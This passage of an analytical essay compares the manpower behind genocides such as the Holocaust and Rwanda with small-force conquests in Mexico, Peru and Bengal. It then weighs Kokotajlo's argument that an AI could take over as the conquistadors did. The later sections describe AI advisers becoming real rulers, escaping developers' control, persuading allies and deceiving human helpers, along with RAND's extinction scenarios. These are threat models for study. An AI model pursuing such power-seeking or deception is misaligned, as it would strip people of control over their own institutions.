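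Koch and colleagues attribute most of the deaths to epidemics. The smallpox of 1520 in Mexico was followed by measles, influenza, typhus and other diseases, each of which could kill people who had survived the earlier ones. If eight diseases arrive in turn and each kills 30 per cent of those still alive, about 6 per cent of the population survives (0.7⁸), a loss close to that in the worst-hit regions. But this assumes no recovery between epidemics, and populations usually do recover. Europe lost a third or more of its people to the Black Death and eventually regained its former size.

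That makes the conditions after the conquest important. Jones, a historian of medicine, objects to the common claim that Indigenous Americans died because they had "no immunity". The phrase does not distinguish between three explanations: they may have lacked protective genes, not caught these diseases as children, or been weakened by hunger and exhaustion. He thinks nobody can now measure how much the first two contributed. There is clearer evidence that each population's fate depended on its living conditions, which colonisers had a great deal of control over.

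People at the time reached a similar view. Livi-Bacci's *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (2006) reports that conquerors, officials and missionaries mentioned disease but also blamed forced labour, overwork, social dislocation and war. Spanish colonists took people from their fields, which left families short of food, and removed others from their homes. W. W. Norton's *The Americas Join the Global Web*, a textbook chapter, estimates that between two and four million Indigenous people became slaves between 1500 and 1800. It adds that hunger and demoralisation can lower resistance to disease. In an epidemic, there might be nobody well enough to nurse the sick or bring in the harvest, so some people who might have recovered starved instead. Couples also had fewer children.

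Disease could still kill on a huge scale without any of this. The epidemic in Tenochtitlan broke out after the city had expelled the Spaniards, and the one that may have killed Huayna Capac came before Pizarro's conquest. Forced labour and displacement probably did most to prevent recovery afterwards. Some colonisers also set out to kill. *Beyond Germs*, an essay collection reviewed in Decker's *Devastation beyond germs*, includes outright genocide among the causes of population loss at particular times and places.

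Most of the deaths, however, did not require anyone to find, transport or guard the victims, tasks that occupied many people in the Holocaust. Infected people carried the diseases along trade routes to places no European had yet seen. The Spaniards built a large organisation in the Americas to collect tribute and labour, so the deaths of their subjects worked against its purpose. Macmillan's *Indigenous Population Loss and Economic Exploitation* describes forced labour as both a cause of the population decline and a response to it. When workers became scarce, royal officials introduced a new labour draft, which took a fixed share of each community for mines, farms and public works. The shortage also encouraged colonists to enslave more people, so each wave of deaths could create conditions for the next.

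The conquerors could not direct or stop the epidemics, even when outbreaks killed their allies and the workers their incomes depended on. The diseases also became less deadly as more people caught them in childhood and survived with some immunity, so millions of people were still alive even after a century of epidemics, war and forced labour.

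## What the killings and the conquests required, side by side

The table compares the main cases. Its third column mixes several kinds of count. The Holocaust figure includes officials who organised deportations from a desk, the Rwandan figure covers only people who joined an attack, and the Mexican figure counts the army at the final siege.

| Case | Who began it | People counted as taking part | Killed or subdued | Duration | Dependence on a state | Part played by local people |
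|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holocaust | Nazi leadership | 200,000–250,000 from the Reich, perhaps 200,000 or more others | about 6 million dead | about 4 years | Very high, across several states | Police, registrars, railwaymen |
| Rwanda | Hutu extremists in Kigali | 175,000–210,000 | about 500,000–660,000 dead | 100 days | High | Most of the attackers |
| Armenians | Ottoman ruling party | No count | 600,000–1.5 million dead | about 2 years | High | Tribesmen, militias, looters |
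| Herero and Nama | German colonial army | over 14,000 soldiers | 53,000–73,000 dead | about 3 years | Troops and supplies from Germany | Guides and auxiliaries |
| Cambodia | Communist Party leaders | about 70,000 soldiers, others uncounted | about 1.9 million dead | under 4 years | The party was the state | Villagers supervised newcomers |
| Moriori | Two Māori tribes | about 900, including children | 1,700 people reduced to 101 | 27 years | None, though Britain let it continue | None |
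| Mexico | Cortés with about 500 men | 900–1,000 Spaniards, 80,000–200,000 allies | Aztec Empire, millions of people | over 2 years | Spanish ships, allied city-states | Nearly all the soldiers |
| Peru | Pizarro with 168 men | over 1,000 Spaniards, allies uncounted | Inca Empire, perhaps 10 million people | 4 to 40 years | Captured Inca administration | Troops, food, puppet rulers |
| Indian Ocean ports | Albuquerque | about 1,000–3,600 in each attack | Three port cities | 8 years | Royal fleet | Some troops, informants |
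| Bengal | East India Company | 3,100 at Plassey, 7,000 at Buxar | perhaps 20 million people or more | 8 years | Chartered company, then Bengal's tax system | Most soldiers, bankers, courtiers |

Small groups began the genocides as well as the conquests. The conquests look remarkable because people usually remember them by the second column and the genocides by the third. In *The Banality of "Ethnic War"* (2000), the political scientist John Mueller cites a list of the 600 or 700 members of the Hutu elite who directed the killing in Rwanda, not many more than the number of Spaniards who landed with Cortés.

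### Deaths per person counted

Dividing the dead by the people who took part seems to measure how much manpower a killing needed. The results vary enormously.

| People counted | Number | Deaths per person counted |
|---|---|---|
| German staff and guards at the three Reinhard camps | 330–495 | 3,000–4,500 |
| Holocaust perpetrators from the Reich | 200,000–250,000 | 24–30 |
| The same, plus 200,000 foreign collaborators | 400,000–450,000 | 13–15 |
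| Attackers in Rwanda (500,000–660,000 dead) | 175,000–210,000 | 2.4–3.8 |
| Spaniards at the siege of Tenochtitlan | 900–1,000 | 100–270 |
| Spaniards and allies at the siege | 81,000–201,000 | 0.5–3 |

The ratio for the Reinhard camps is roughly 800 to 1,900 times the Rwandan one, but it covers only the last stage of the operation. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men and put 45,000 people on trains to Treblinka, or 90 for each man. At that rate, filling the trains for all 1.5 million victims would have taken nearly 17,000 men, and counting them would bring the ratio below 90. This is only an illustration, because other units helped the battalion, and it still leaves out the railwaymen and everyone who had run the ghettos.

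For the Holocaust as a whole, the number of deaths per perpetrator depends on who counts as a perpetrator. Goldhagen (2009), in *How They Are Implemented*, counts anyone who knowingly contributed in some tangible way, including people who supplied the killing institutions. He suggests that half a million Germans may have taken part in murdering the Jews, which would mean 12 deaths each, but he does not explain how he arrived at half a million. He also writes of "many millions" of perpetrators, but that includes everyone who helped to run the wider system of forced labour. A ratio based on that larger number would also have to include the deaths of that system's other victims.

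Goldhagen also says Straus's estimate for Rwanda is far too low, citing Rwanda's justice minister, who told him in 2008 that local courts had convicted about 900,000 people of taking part in mass murder. The later study of the trial records undermines this objection, since it found that more than 600,000 people were guilty only of property crimes.

The Rwandan ratio is also misleading because a small minority of attackers probably did most of the killing, so an average of two to four deaths per attacker describes very few of them. Straus argued that researchers could reliably use an average to estimate the number of perpetrators only if they had a representative sample of perpetrators and knew how many people each had killed, and nobody had such data.

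At Tenochtitlan, the Spaniards made up between 0.4 and 1.2 per cent of the attacking army. That share understates their role, because their ships cut the city's supplies and their leader ended up in control. But leaving out their allies exaggerates what the Spaniards did by themselves. When the allies are included, the conquest killed between half a person and three people per attacker, so it may have needed as many attackers for each death as the Rwandan genocide did. The comparison is loose, because the deaths cover the whole campaign and include people who died of hunger and disease.

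### Finding, disarming and gathering the victims

Before most of the killing, the organisers of a genocide also had to identify the victims, deal with those who could fight, and get the rest within reach.

| | Identifying | Disarming | Gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holocaust | Registers, or posters ordering Jews to report | Confiscation in Germany, military conquest elsewhere | Ghettos, transit camps, trains |
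| Rwanda | Neighbours and identity cards | No separate step | Victims sought shelter in churches and schools |
| Armenians | Local officials' lists | Conscription, then labour battalions | Convoys and camps |
| Herero | No register | Battle and pursuit | Herero had already assembled at the Waterberg |
| Cambodia | Origin in a city, family biographies | Victory in a civil war | Evacuation to cooperatives |

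Identifying people usually took little effort because someone had already collected most of the information for another purpose. Dutch clerks had kept population files for municipal business, and Belgian colonial officials had recorded every Rwandan's ethnicity.

A government could disarm people easily only if they still obeyed it. The Ottoman war minister could disarm Armenian soldiers with an order because they were already in his army. Germany had to ship 14,000 soldiers to Africa to defeat the Herero, and the Khmer Rouge fought a five-year civil war before they could empty a single large city. In Poland, Germany had to defeat the Polish army to gain control of the country's Jews, who had no army of their own.

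The effort needed to gather the victims varied most, and organisers who saved effort here often needed more of it later. The Germans took more than two years to set up and fill the ghettos in Poland, and the work occupied city administrators, food offices and police. Afterwards a few hundred men could run the camps. In Rwanda, tens of thousands of Tutsi went to churches and schools on their own, with no effort from the organisers, but finding those who hid elsewhere took large parties of local men.

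Goldhagen adds that planners usually target the victims' leaders first, who are the people most able to organise resistance. Conquerors also went after leaders, but often wanted them alive. Pizarro used Atahualpa's authority to keep an army of at least 40,000 men in its camp. The Ottoman government could remove people who might have led a revolt by murdering Armenian politicians and clergy, but it could not use their authority to command anyone.

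### Stanton's stages

Gregory Stanton, the president of the campaign group Genocide Watch, proposed the best-known general model of such steps. *The Eight Stages of Genocide* (Stanton, 1998) lists classification, symbolization, dehumanization, organization, polarization, preparation, extermination and denial. A later ten-stage version adds discrimination after symbolization and persecution just before extermination. The Holocaust Memorial Day Trust's summary puts death lists, ghettos, deportation and the seizure of property under persecution, so most of the work in the table above belongs to that one stage.

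The Holocaust fits the model well, because Hilberg's stages run in much the same order. Rwanda fits less well. The colonial identity cards match the early stages, and Goldhagen reports more than a dozen smaller massacres before 1994, which he regards as trial runs. But no one confined the Tutsi in ghettos first, and the main killing began within hours of the president's death.

The other cases fit less well. The killing of the Herero began with no marking of victims and little preparation. The Khmer Rouge created the category of New People by expelling them from the cities, so it classified and persecuted these victims at the same time. The Armenian case blurs the line between persecution and extermination, because expulsion into the desert was a way of killing. Stanton makes this point himself in disputing another scholar's account of the deportations.

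Stanton writes that the process is not linear, that later stages logically presuppose earlier ones, and that the earlier ones continue throughout. This makes the model hard to refute but weaker as a forecast. Killers must classify people before they can single out a group, but *Ten Stages of Genocide* (Bratyanski, 2024), a version of the text for schools, accepts that all cultures classify people. It also warns that genocide is most likely in very segregated societies. In Rwanda, however, Hutu and Tutsi lived in the same villages and often married each other, so the important divisions were political rather than residential.

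Stanton's model was meant for prevention. According to the Perpetrator Studies Network (2023), it sets out countermeasures for each stage, and a list of warning signs can help with prevention even if events occur in a different order. *Koncepce genocidy* (Bauer, 2022) reviews several such models and their critics, and recommends developing a better one. For a comparison with conquest, the main gap in Stanton's model is that it doesn't estimate how many people each stage requires.

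### Does genocide need mass participation?

In *Final solutions* (2001), a doctoral thesis with eight case studies, Benjamin Valentino argues that society at large plays a smaller role in mass killing than most people assume. He argues that mass killing usually starts with a small group of political or military leaders who see it as a way to achieve an important goal or remove a threat. They often carry it out without active public support, and he writes that it is "rarely a popular enterprise in which neighbor turns against neighbor". His later book, *Final Solutions*, defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years, so it covers many campaigns that were not genocides under the Convention.

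In his review of the book for the Wilson Quarterly, Stanton objects to this choice of cases. He accepts only three of the eight (the Armenians, the Holocaust and Rwanda) as genocides in law, and thinks the other five, including Cambodia and Stalin's Soviet Union, favour a theory about leaders protecting their power. He also thinks Valentino never adequately explains why leaders wanted to get rid of a group that posed no real threat, as the Jews posed none to Germany. But their dispute is about motives. Stanton agrees with Valentino that removing the leaders is the best way to prevent mass killing, which makes sense only if the leaders matter a great deal.

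Valentino claims that a few leaders may start a genocide and that a few people may be enough to carry it out. One claim can be true without the other. A few leaders started every genocide in the table, except possibly that of the Moriori, where the invaders acted as two tribes. The second claim fits Cambodia much better than Rwanda, because the Khmer Rouge could control people through their rations, while the Rwandan organisers relied on close-range attacks in thousands of places at once.

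Mueller takes the second claim further. He studied the wars in Croatia and Bosnia in the early 1990s. Only half of Serbia's reservists reported for duty, and only 15 per cent in Belgrade. Some 150,000 or more young men emigrated or went into hiding. Politicians therefore recruited football hooligans, street gangs and prisoners released for the purpose. A small armed band would take over a town and terrorise people from the other ethnic group until they left. Many journalists had instead described the wars as neighbours turning on one another out of ancient hatred.

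These bands were often small, but they mostly drove people out. Families who hear that armed men have killed people in the next village may leave before the men reach them. To kill a whole group, the attackers would have had to stop those families from leaving. When Serb forces set out to kill most of the men at Srebrenica in 1995, they used a much larger organisation and killed about 8,000 men and boys. Goldhagen writes that more than 17,000 Serbs served in the institutions that murdered or expelled the town's Bosniaks.

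Mueller then applies his argument to Rwanda, where he estimates there were about 50,000 hard-core killers. He calculates that if each had killed one person a week for 100 days, more than 700,000 people would have died, and concludes that these men could easily have carried out the genocide by themselves. They made up about 2 per cent of Hutu males over the age of 13. Even if 200,000 people took part, he adds, that would be less than 9 per cent of that group.

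The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on each killer finding a victim every week. Neighbours pointed out where Tutsi lived, and local men guarded roadblocks and joined the searches. Mueller describes some of these people as doing "nothing more" than that, but without them the 50,000 would have had to find hidden people in places they didn't know. In many places the killing also went much faster than one victim per killer per week. In Maraba, most of the local Tutsi were dead within four days.

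Mueller's percentages also make participation look rarer than Straus's do, because he includes teenagers and old men in the population he compares the attackers with. Straus compares attackers only with Hutu men aged 18 to 54, which gives 14 to 17 per cent. Both sets of percentages support Mueller's view that this was not a war of all against all, but they do not show that a much smaller number of attackers would have been enough.

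Rogall starts from a similar number of armed men, about 50,000, but argues that the death toll was possible only because hundreds of thousands of civilians joined them. His rainfall study suggests that the armed men brought in most of those civilians. This supports a middle position, in which a small organised force was necessary and worked largely by recruiting others. The study does not test whether the armed men could have killed as many people without civilian help. McDoom (2005), in *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers*, adds two conditions for that recruitment: many Hutu already believed that the Tutsi meant to restore their old dominance, and state institutions committed themselves to the killing.

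Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, writes that mass killing generally needs "the support or acquiescence of substantial sections of societies" for months or years, and notes that scholars disagree about how much. A regime that needs support has to find people who will do the work, while one that needs acquiescence has to keep people from interfering. More than four in five Hutu men, for example, could stay at home without stopping the Rwandan genocide. Every large genocide in the table needed some support and some acquiescence.

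The amount of support also depended on the methods and on the state. Ahram (2014), in *The Role of State-Sponsored Militias in Genocide*, places mass killings on a spectrum by how much governments rely on armed groups outside the state, with camps run by a bureaucracy near one end and civil wars in collapsed states at the other. He thinks Valentino underrates how independently such groups can act. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, the army instigated the killing of suspected communists, but Muslim youth groups did much of it and used it to settle local quarrels. A weak government may thus need more outside helpers than a strong one and have less control over whom they kill.

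Nuclear war is at the far end of Ahram's line, beyond the camps, with a tiny part of a government able to kill an enormous number of people. No one has fought such a war, but the possibility shows that genocide does not by definition require mass participation. The killers in these cases needed many people because they used guns, machetes, trains and hunger against victims who could hide or run.

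### Aim, prior control or counting

Part of the contrast between genocide and conquest comes from who is counted. The usual account of the fall of Tenochtitlan omits most of the manpower, which came from the Tlaxcalans and Spain's other local allies. The usual account of British India similarly omits the sepoys, the Indian soldiers who made up most of the army. If we count the attackers in Rwanda as participants, we should count these soldiers and allies too.

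The Spaniards still needed less than the organisers of a genocide did. Tlaxcala already had an army and its own reasons to fight the Aztecs, so Cortés did not have to raise or train that army, and Tlaxcala's cities helped to feed him. He needed perhaps a thousand people who wanted Spanish rule and many more who wanted something else that he could help them get. Genocidal regimes also used people who did not share their aims, such as careerists in German offices and looters in Rwanda, but they usually had to organise much of the work themselves, through their own police, army and officials. Counting participants also cannot explain how 168 men with almost no allies captured an emperor at Cajamarca. However, they did not yet control his empire, and they needed Andean help to keep what they had won.

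Prior control explains another part of the contrast. Conquerors start outside a country and have to break into it, while the organisers of most genocides already governed their victims or had just defeated the army that protected them. Counts of Holocaust perpetrators leave out most of the soldiers who conquered Poland and the western Soviet Union, although without those soldiers the killers could not have reached most of their victims. The Rwandan and Ottoman governments inherited the control they used. An outside force that wanted to destroy a large population would first have to do much of what a conqueror does, and then carry out the killing.

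The German occupations of Denmark and the Netherlands help show whether the aim itself matters, because Germany tried to rule each population and destroy part of it. In Denmark, most people obeyed the occupiers, who did not have to find and guard each of them, but the round-up of October 1943 failed to catch most of the country's Jews. Denmark is an imperfect test because its government had stopped cooperating that August and Sweden was close by. In the Netherlands, where civil servants and police kept helping, the Germans deported most of the Jews. Even there, the deportations needed special registers, raids and trains, on top of the administration that governed everyone else.

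A ruler who wants obedience can also tolerate a lot of failure. The Spaniards governed Peru for 35 years while an independent Inca state survived in Vilcabamba, and the Company left many Indian princes on their thrones. Killers who want to destroy a whole group have to find the people who hide, which gets harder as the killing goes on. This difference is smaller when killers aim to destroy only part of a group, as in Myanmar.

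The advantage of conquest also depends on having someone to rule through. De Soto's 600 men failed in the south-eastern United States partly because each captured chief could command only his own people. Tasmania had no ruler or tax system to take over, and no captured leader could have made the other bands obey the British.

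## The conquests as a precedent for AI takeover

Having someone to rule through is also central to the argument that Daniel Kokotajlo built on these conquests in 2020. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque won with a tiny share of the world's resources, even though they knew little about their targets and quarrelled among themselves. Kokotajlo thinks they are counterexamples to a common view of AI takeover. In that view, an AI system that starts in a laboratory with little money and no army could take over the world only by becoming stronger than the rest of it combined, which would take something close to godlike intelligence or technology.

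### From better weapons to AI advisers

Kokotajlo accepts that the conquerors needed better technology, but he thinks their lead was too small to explain the result. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he pointed out that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He asks readers to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. They would have known the country far better than he did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico.

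He suggests that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy. The conquerors knew how to win allies and when they could get away with breaking their word. He attributes this skill to experience more than talent. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for decades.

The talk generalizes this into a model of military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". In this model, a conqueror offers a better Schelling point than his rivals do. A Schelling point is a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. The conqueror defeats his rivals one at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next fight. A force of 500 that doubles eight times grows to 128,000. A force that loses more than it gains at each step shrinks, as Narváez's did in Florida.

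Kokotajlo argues that an AI system could follow the same path, with greater intelligence taking the place of experience. It might need only better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda, and no new physical technology. He imagines a war between two groups of humans in which the group with AI advisers wins. By the end, the advisers have become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to suppress the rest.

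According to the figures Kokotajlo quotes, Cortés had 80,000 to 200,000 local allies at the siege of Tenochtitlan, and the Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. The view he opposes is therefore partly right, because the winning side had to roughly match its opponents by the end. But Cortés could gain that strength after he arrived. If the analogy holds, the number of people willing to side with an AI system matters at least as much as what the system can do alone.

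### Disease and disorder

Several readers, among them Matthew Barnett, objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo answered that no epidemic helped Albuquerque, and that an empire that had lost nine tenths of its people would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. The objectors thought this missed the point, since a society that loses so many people may also lose its chain of command. They also argued that if small forces win only against societies already in chaos, we should worry more about what causes the chaos. Kokotajlo then added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least."

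The exchange overestimated how far the population had collapsed by the time Cortés and Pizarro made their conquests. Most of the collapse in the Americas came afterward. Cortés had already allied with Tlaxcala when smallpox reached central Mexico, and the disease killed his allies too.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the caveat, saying that he had read three long history books and that his original claims were correct. Before reading one of them, a nineteenth-century history of both conquests, he recorded his predictions in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He was 80 per cent confident that, after reading the book, he would give Cortés more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without the disease. He did, and thought the chance might exceed 50 per cent.

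He was right to write his predictions down in advance, but he also judged the results himself, and one of his reasons is doubtful. He wrote that Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. Townsend rejects this claim because she thinks Cortés did not seize Moctezuma until April 1520. Still, a 10 per cent chance is a modest claim, and the Tlaxcalan alliance alone might be enough to support it.

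It was reasonable to withdraw the caveat about disease, but the caveat about disorder should have stayed in some form. Pizarro arrived during a war of succession, Cortés found cities that hated paying tribute, and Clive benefited from a plot at the nawab's court. Kokotajlo's better reply is that such divisions are common. Almost every large society has some group that would welcome outside help against its rulers.

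### Skill or circumstance

Hernando de Soto's career is a rough test of the theory that experience explained the victories. He had been at Cajamarca with Pizarro, but when he tried seizing rulers in Florida, none of them commanded enough people for the method to work, so experience alone was clearly not enough. It may still have helped where the conditions were right, but Kokotajlo's cases, which he chose for their success, cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of those conditions.

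The way the Aztecs governed also made their empire easier to break up. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire* explains that they relied on tribute instead of occupying the provinces, which let them manage with a smaller standing force. They also used plundered luxury goods to persuade nearby city-states to join new conquests. Governing this way took fewer resources while the Aztecs were winning, but it left armed cities whose support depended partly on expecting more victories. Cortés could recruit these cities without exceptional skill.

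A critic who replied to Kokotajlo's predictions went further and said that the Spaniards had not really conquered these regions. The critic argued that they had toppled two fairly new and unpopular empires with local help, that most people came under Spanish control much later, and that the more fragmented Maya proved more resilient. Kokotajlo replied that a society has been conquered once it has no realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. By that definition, Peru was conquered in about 1537 rather than on the afternoon at Cajamarca. The definition is useful for AI because people could lose control well before daily life changed.

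### Whether AI systems would be outsiders

The Spaniards gained much from being strangers. They had no part in the old wars of central Mexico, so cities that distrusted one another could each make a deal with them. Nobody in Mexico knew how many more Spaniards might come, and the Spanish ships and home ports were out of reach. Kokotajlo notes that claiming to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience.

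An AI system would share some of these advantages. Rival governments or companies might all accept its help without knowing exactly what it could do. It would also start with far more information than Cortés had, since developers train these systems on an enormous amount of human writing. Kokotajlo instead stresses how little the conquerors knew at first, and argues that a system that learns quickly could be dangerous even if it started out knowing as little.

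Humans, however, built the system and own the computers it runs on. They can test it, copy it and compare its behaviour in different situations, none of which Moctezuma could do with the Spaniards. An AI system would have to escape this control before it became more like a foreign power.

Several AI systems might also compete. The discussion of *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* raises the possibility that humanity could fend off the first would-be conqueror. Kokotajlo expects rivalry to help less, because the conquistadors fought one another and still won. In Peru, Spanish civil wars did not free the Incas, partly because each Spanish side had Andean allies. People could benefit from competition between AI systems only if they kept enough organisation of their own to exploit it.

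### Capturing a state through its ruler

While captive, Atahualpa could keep several armies from acting because his officers obeyed him personally and had no agreed successor to follow. Most modern states have rules for replacing a leader who dies or cannot act, so kidnapping or deceiving one president would achieve less. The world as a whole also has no single ruler, so in this respect it is more like the lands of the Maya, or the chiefdoms that de Soto crossed, than the Inca Empire.

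Modern administrations have a different weakness, which is that officials tend to obey whoever holds the right offices. Rwanda's extremists took over key government posts within hours of the president's death, and orders kept reaching the villages. Dutch civil servants kept working for a German commissioner after their queen and cabinet had left. Kokotajlo's AI advisers would not need to seize anyone if officials came to depend on their advice. One system could also advise many governments at once, which would connect states in a way that the separate Maya kingdoms never were. So far this is only a possibility, and it would fail if officials checked the advice or used systems from competing suppliers.

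Size also limited earlier empires. In the written comments on Kokotajlo's talk, a reader asked why nobody had ever conquered the world if each conquest makes the next one easier. One reply was that communication gets harder over long distances and across languages, and that a group loses cohesion as its enemies become weaker and more distant. AI systems could translate and send messages almost instantly, so the first limit might hardly affect them. It is less clear whether many copies of a system, or the people working for them, would stay united after winning.

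### What a warning is worth

Pizarro interviewed Cortés before sailing, but as far as Kokotajlo could find, the Incas knew nothing about the fall of Mexico. He thinks this ignorance led them to make at least three mistakes. They let Pizarro pass their defences, walked into his ambush unarmed, and obeyed their captive emperor while his captors stalled for time. He believes the Aztecs would have crushed Cortés, and much larger invasions after him, if they had somehow watched the Spaniards in Spain and the Caribbean for twenty years before he arrived.

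This counts against his own analogy, because people have been discussing AI takeover for years. But that warning is only general, and Moctezuma let the Spaniards into his capital even though his messengers had followed their march closely. Warnings also do little to deter people who expect to gain from the newcomer. The Tlaxcalans wanted the Spaniards as allies partly because they had fought them and knew how dangerous they were.

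Even with hindsight, we may not be able to find a good plan. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* goes through the Aztecs' options and finds no clear best one. Killing Cortés would have bought time but might have brought a larger invasion, and joining him early might have saved lives but lost the Aztecs their independence. The essay presents the Māori as a more hopeful case. They adopted firearms through trade, built sophisticated fortifications, and sometimes held off larger British forces. They lost most of their land but kept more legal recognition than Aboriginal Australians did, though Britain's changing attitudes to colonisation also contributed to this.

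The Incas of 1536 had learned how to fight horsemen, but by then they could not stop more ships from landing. For AI, an early warning would mean finding a dangerous system while people can still cut it off from computing power and human helpers.

### The analogy in 2025 and 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the Aztecs in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A review quoted in Book Marks' *5 reviews you need to read this week* (2025) mentions a parable about "Aztec warriors unaware of guns" and complains that the book's parables sometimes read like gibberish. Collier complains more generally in *More Was Possible* about examples that "don't quite make sense".

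A story about unknown guns illustrates the idea that people can lose to a technology they never imagined, which is nearly the opposite of Kokotajlo's point. It describes the actual war less well, since Kokotajlo concluded from his reading that hand-held guns had not mattered much and ranked horses and steel armour above them. The conquest also gives little support to a claim about extinction, because the Spaniards wanted the people alive as subjects.

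*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, stays closer to Kokotajlo. It credits Cortés with good timing, alliances with discontented peoples and calculated terror, and argues that a superintelligence would have a far larger advantage in foresight than he did. The essay describes Cortés as using his allies, but the Tlaxcalans were also using him. When a reader raised the missing cases, its author agreed that including successful defences would have made the essay stronger.

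### Persuading people and making allies

If takeover depends on diplomacy, evidence about how well AI systems persuade people is relevant. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift towards the proposal, compared with the shift after a chat about something unrelated.

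| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed minds more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

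In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser by 7 pence, again compared with an unrelated chat.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that they tested only text conversations between strangers, with little at stake, and that negotiators or politicians might do better than their human persuaders did.

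Building an alliance is a different task from the one in the experiments, where nobody argued the other side. Cortés needed a few rulers to commit armies for more than a year, and one of Tlaxcala's commanders argued against him throughout. The Tlaxcalan council also bargained for control of other cities, and many of Cortés's allies went home when he seemed to be losing. The allies stayed or left according to what they expected to gain, and a stream of factual claims might not have changed those expectations. Speed is also much less of an advantage when persuading a council that can deliberate for days and check what it hears.

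*Artificial Influence* (2023) lists reasons AI systems might persuade better than people, including that they never tire and have no reputation to worry about. Tirelessness would help in long negotiations, but having no reputation to lose could be a handicap, because an ally who risks an army needs some reason to trust the other side's promises. An AI system would have to earn that trust through a record of useful help, or offer something valuable in advance.

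The experiments may also understate how much influence a familiar AI adviser could have. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people can talk to an AI system many times, and that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow. An official who has relied on a system's advice for years may follow its recommendations without much persuasion.

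## Whether AI would still need human participants

An AI system that gained power by advising officials would depend on those officials and on the soldiers and workers who obeyed them. If it then tried to kill everyone, it would be killing its own helpers. The difficulty of extermination therefore depends partly on how much of the work machines could do without people. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report from the American think tank RAND, addresses this problem.

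### RAND's three scenarios

Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They set aside whether an AI system would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could.

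They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens, and the deliberate heating of the planet with powerful greenhouse gases. The table combines Vermeer's account with passages from the report that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

| Scenario | Could it kill everyone? | RAND's conclusion about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, because people are too numerous and spread out | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
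| Engineered pathogens | Possibly, if the attacker also reached isolated survivors | Could not tell how likely, could not rule it out |
| Deliberate heating | Yes, on a large enough scale | Unclear what AI would contribute |

Survivors are the main obstacle to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The organisers of the Holocaust had a similar problem on a smaller scale in late 1942, when the Jews still alive in occupied Poland were the hardest to find. To cause extinction, someone would have to reach every remote community on Earth, including those that had deliberately cut themselves off.

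Vermeer concludes that each scenario would be "immensely challenging" to carry out and that none could happen by accident. But his team did not confirm its hypothesis. They call deliberate heating a "potential falsification" of it, although AI's role in that scenario is unclear. They also accept that an attacker might combine several methods and that a population reduced by one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next, so judging each method separately may make extinction look harder than it is.

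Vermeer's team identified four things an AI system would need to do to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as its objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people into helping while hiding what it was doing, and keep running with nobody left to maintain it. The team thinks the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

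The last two requirements conflict to some extent, because the AI system would need people's help at first and would later have to keep running after their deaths. According to the report, the infrastructure that AI runs on at present would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. None of the regimes in the historical cases had this problem, because each left most of the population alive to grow food and run the railways, and even the Khmer Rouge relied on other people's labour.

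### The Dutch surrender of 1940

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, published a reply a month later, objecting that RAND had considered only three methods and that a system much more intelligent than the researchers might find others. This is a fair objection to the list of scenarios, but it has less force against the fourth requirement, since any AI system would need electricity and working computers whatever weapon it chose.

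The Observatory mainly argued that RAND had overlooked the usual way of taking power. Conquerors usually show enough strength to make most people stop resisting, rather than killing all their subjects, much as in Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors. The Observatory's example was the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. It counted 1,150 deaths, about 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million people. The Observatory argued that once an AI system had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

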